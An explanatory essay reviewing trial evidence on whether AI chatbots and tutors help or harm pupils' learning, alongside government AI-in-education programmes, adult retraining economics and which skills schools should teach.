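AI could help schools by giving every pupil a patient tutor, or it could do pupils' thinking for them. To find out which, researchers give some learners AI and then test everyone without it. They report the difference in average scores between the two groups in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD, the median in a review of 747 trials of educational programmes, would move an average pupil past about 4 per cent of the others.

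An early warning came from a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions on maths. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version that gave hints and withheld answers. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the ChatGPT group solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17 per cent worse on the later test. The hints group solved 127 per cent more practice problems but did no better on the test than the textbook group.

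Later trials have given more encouraging results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations (SD) higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the second result was marginally significant. Across 14 other trials, the average effect was 0.19 SD, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.08 to 0.29.

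The average hides large differences. The table uses Contractor and Reyes's figures for tests that learners took without AI.

| Trial | Learners | Unrestricted chatbot | Guided or restricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, school maths | 839 | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Munich, programming | 275 | −0.01 SD | −0.07 SD |
| Nottingham, Esperanto | 572 | +0.04 SD | −0.12 SD |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | 95 | +0.09 SD | +0.86 SD |
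| Nigeria, English after school | 759 | – | +0.24 SD |
| Sierra Leone, maths lessons | 1,423 | – | +0.26 SD |

Guidance alone does not explain which trials succeeded, since guided learners in Munich and Nottingham gained nothing. The programmes in Nigeria and Sierra Leone worked in ordinary schools with teachers in charge. Nigeria's ran after school, while Sierra Leone's used AI in half of each week's maths lessons for eight weeks. The largest gain comes from the smallest trial, where one unusual group can greatly shift the result.

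How students used the chatbot seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations and found that most users asked for explanations, while about 9 per cent had ChatGPT write the essay. Their essays were 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. This comparison covers only six or seven students, who chose to use the tool that way. Experiments that steer learners towards asking for explanations provide stronger evidence, and four out of six raised later scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

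Harvard researchers got an even better result with an AI tutor they designed for one physics course. PYMNTS's *AI May Be the Classroom's Most Unlikely Ally* reports that students who used the tutor learned more than twice as much as students in a well-run class. The students were highly motivated, however, and few school systems could build a tutor for every course.

### What happens outside the laboratory?

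Many pupils use AI to finish their homework. The largest study of this, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. After they started using AI, pupils' homework scores rose by 18 per cent and they finished each assignment about 30 per cent faster. Their marks in monthly exams without AI fell by 20 per cent within six months. Marks also fell by 18 per cent in college entrance exams and 24 per cent in high-school entrance exams. The full loss in entrance-exam marks took about two years to appear, so trials that last a few weeks would miss most of it.

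Around four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework so quickly and with such good marks that they were probably copying answers. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 per cent, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 per cent.

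These losses are large enough to need careful checking. Strömberg and colleagues compared pupils who took up AI with pupils who did not, but a teenager who was losing interest in school might both start copying answers and do worse in exams. Pupils also reported from memory, with help from their account records, when they had started. If the estimate is right and 80 per cent of pupils eventually lose a fifth of their marks, the county's average would fall by about 16 per cent, which its schools would almost certainly notice. Still, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in millions of answers on a commercial maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, pupils spent less time on problems and learned less from them.

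AI tutors provided by universities can fail too. The University of Maryland wanted to give an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students and tested it first. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, assigned it at random to half of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in autumn 2025. In courses where some sections had the tutor and others did not, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also participated far less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11 per cent involved practice or preparing for tests. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could affect the result, and across all courses the fall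 in grades was smaller and only marginally significant.

In schools, the more common problem is that pupils ignore the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils without giving answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as the same practice website does without AI. The typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and often just typed an answer or clicked a suggested question. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) cites a study in which 40 to 47 per cent of pupils left to work alone never opened the program.

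Teachers may be able to improve on this. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona project in which teachers chose the problems and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. The half of the 6,000 pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who did less. Keener pupils may have practised more, so the study cannot show that the tutor caused the gain.

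AI may also help pupils more when it assists a tutor. In a British trial, human tutors checked and edited an AI's messages before sending them to pupils. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports that these pupils solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils whose tutors worked alone. The trial had only 165 pupils, and the company running it sells tutoring. The method would still suit a school system that already pays for tutors, because tutors in the trial approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no editing and could therefore help more pupils each.

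By the time research on AI in schools is published, the AI it tested is always out of date. The Turkish trial tested GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in a scientific journal in 2025. Maryland tested a tutor built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and published the results in October 2026. A better model might explain more clearly, but it would also do homework more accurately, so schools cannot assume that the losses will disappear as AI improves. The simplest precaution is to base grades on work that pupils do without AI, so that copying answers does not raise their grades.

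### What have school systems begun?

Several governments have started without waiting for this evidence. In September 2025, Estonia began AI Leap, a programme to give about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades free access to AI tools and to train their teachers. Estonia has only about 1.4 million people and its schools have used digital systems for years, so a larger country would find the plan harder to copy.

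China has emphasised lessons about AI and stricter limits on its use. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. Under national guidance from the same year, primary pupils should not use open-ended chatbots on their own. The losses that Strömberg and colleagues found in one county suggest that such limits matter, but pupils there used ordinary apps at home, which shows how hard the limits are to enforce.

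The United States leaves schooling mainly to states and local districts, so the April 2025 executive order on AI education can encourage districts but cannot set what they teach. The order set up a White House task force, a national competition for pupils, and plans for teacher training and apprenticeships.

The OECD and the European Commission have drafted a framework for what pupils should know about AI, including how to judge its answers and when not to use it. The OECD plans to test these skills in PISA 2029, so comparable results will not exist before the end of the decade, when children who started school in 2026 will be nine or ten.

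These programmes can report how many pupils have access, but access is a poor measure of learning, as the Tennessee trial showed. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect, none of them on pupils in American schools. A country could gather better evidence cheaply by introducing AI in randomly chosen schools a year before the others. Few ministries do this, because parents object when their children's school has to wait.

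### Retraining people who already work

Adults who left school before 2026 would have to learn the new skills some other way. The effects of retraining range from none to very good.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied people in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s. Among those aged 35 and over, a year at a community college raised later earnings by about 8 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women. Older workers gained about as much per year of study as younger ones, but fewer of them enrolled. But a national experiment with US government training grants found no gain in earnings after 30 months.

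Programmes that train people for particular jobs in one local industry have done better. They work with employers, teach a recognised qualification and help graduates find a job. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found that they raised earnings by more than a tenth, and by about a third in the best case. The programmes also screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so not everyone who needs a new occupation is likely to gain as much.

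Faster change would make retraining less worthwhile even if courses stayed as good as they are now. A worker who gives up a year's pay to earn 10 per cent more needs ten years to get the money back. A 60-year-old would retire before then, and a 30-year-old would lose money if the new skill became obsolete after eight years. A six-month course that raises pay by 20 per cent pays for itself in two and a half years. If skills became obsolete sooner, governments would have to favour short courses tied to job vacancies, or pay people while they studied.

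They would also need many more places. If each of the 165 million people in the US labour force retrained for one year in ten, about 16.5 million would be studying at any time, nearly as many as now attend all the country's colleges and universities. Suppes expected organised education to become normal for adults of almost every age by 2084. Singapore has moved in that direction, and in 2024 gave 4,000 Singapore dollars in training credit to every citizen aged 40 or over.

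AI might make adult courses cheaper, but studies of learning at work disagree as much as those in schools. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of juniors. They also describe an experiment in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI scored substantially worse on a test than those who learned without it. If the pattern among lawyers is general, AI helps people extend skills they already have more than it helps beginners, the people retraining is for.

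### What should people learn?

The skills that employers need now and that some reformers want schools to teach, such as programming or using AI tools, pay well at first and then lose value. The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that American graduates in applied technical subjects start with much higher pay than others, but lose more than half of that advantage within about ten years because the skills their jobs require keep changing. Eric Hanushek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 countries, where people with vocational schooling found jobs more easily when young but were less likely to be employed later in life than people with a general education.

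Others argue for broad knowledge and judgement, which stay useful for longer. A pupil who cannot do the maths cannot tell whether a chatbot has done it correctly. Results in the OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) suggest that many pupils lack this foundation. Almost two-thirds of 15-year-olds in member countries could solve problems with digital tools at the expected level, but only half could do so and also reached basic proficiency in reading, maths and science. The OECD concludes that pupils need both digital skills and these basics. But school hours are limited, and for a child who will work until the 2080s, the evidence on pay favours putting general education first and teaching particular tools late and briefly.

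Neither kind of education would guarantee a wage if machines could do most paid work. Schools would then have to prepare people to use their time well, a need John Maynard Keynes anticipated in 1930 when he predicted a fifteen-hour working week within a century. Having more free time does not seem to be enough for people to use it well. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the only large factory closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that unemployed people read less, although they had more time. Library loans fell by about half in two years, even after the library stopped charging. The villagers were also poor and had lost their work against their will, so people with a secure income might do better.

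A child who starts school in 2026 will finish in 2038, so schools will have to choose what to teach before anyone knows how much paid work will remain.
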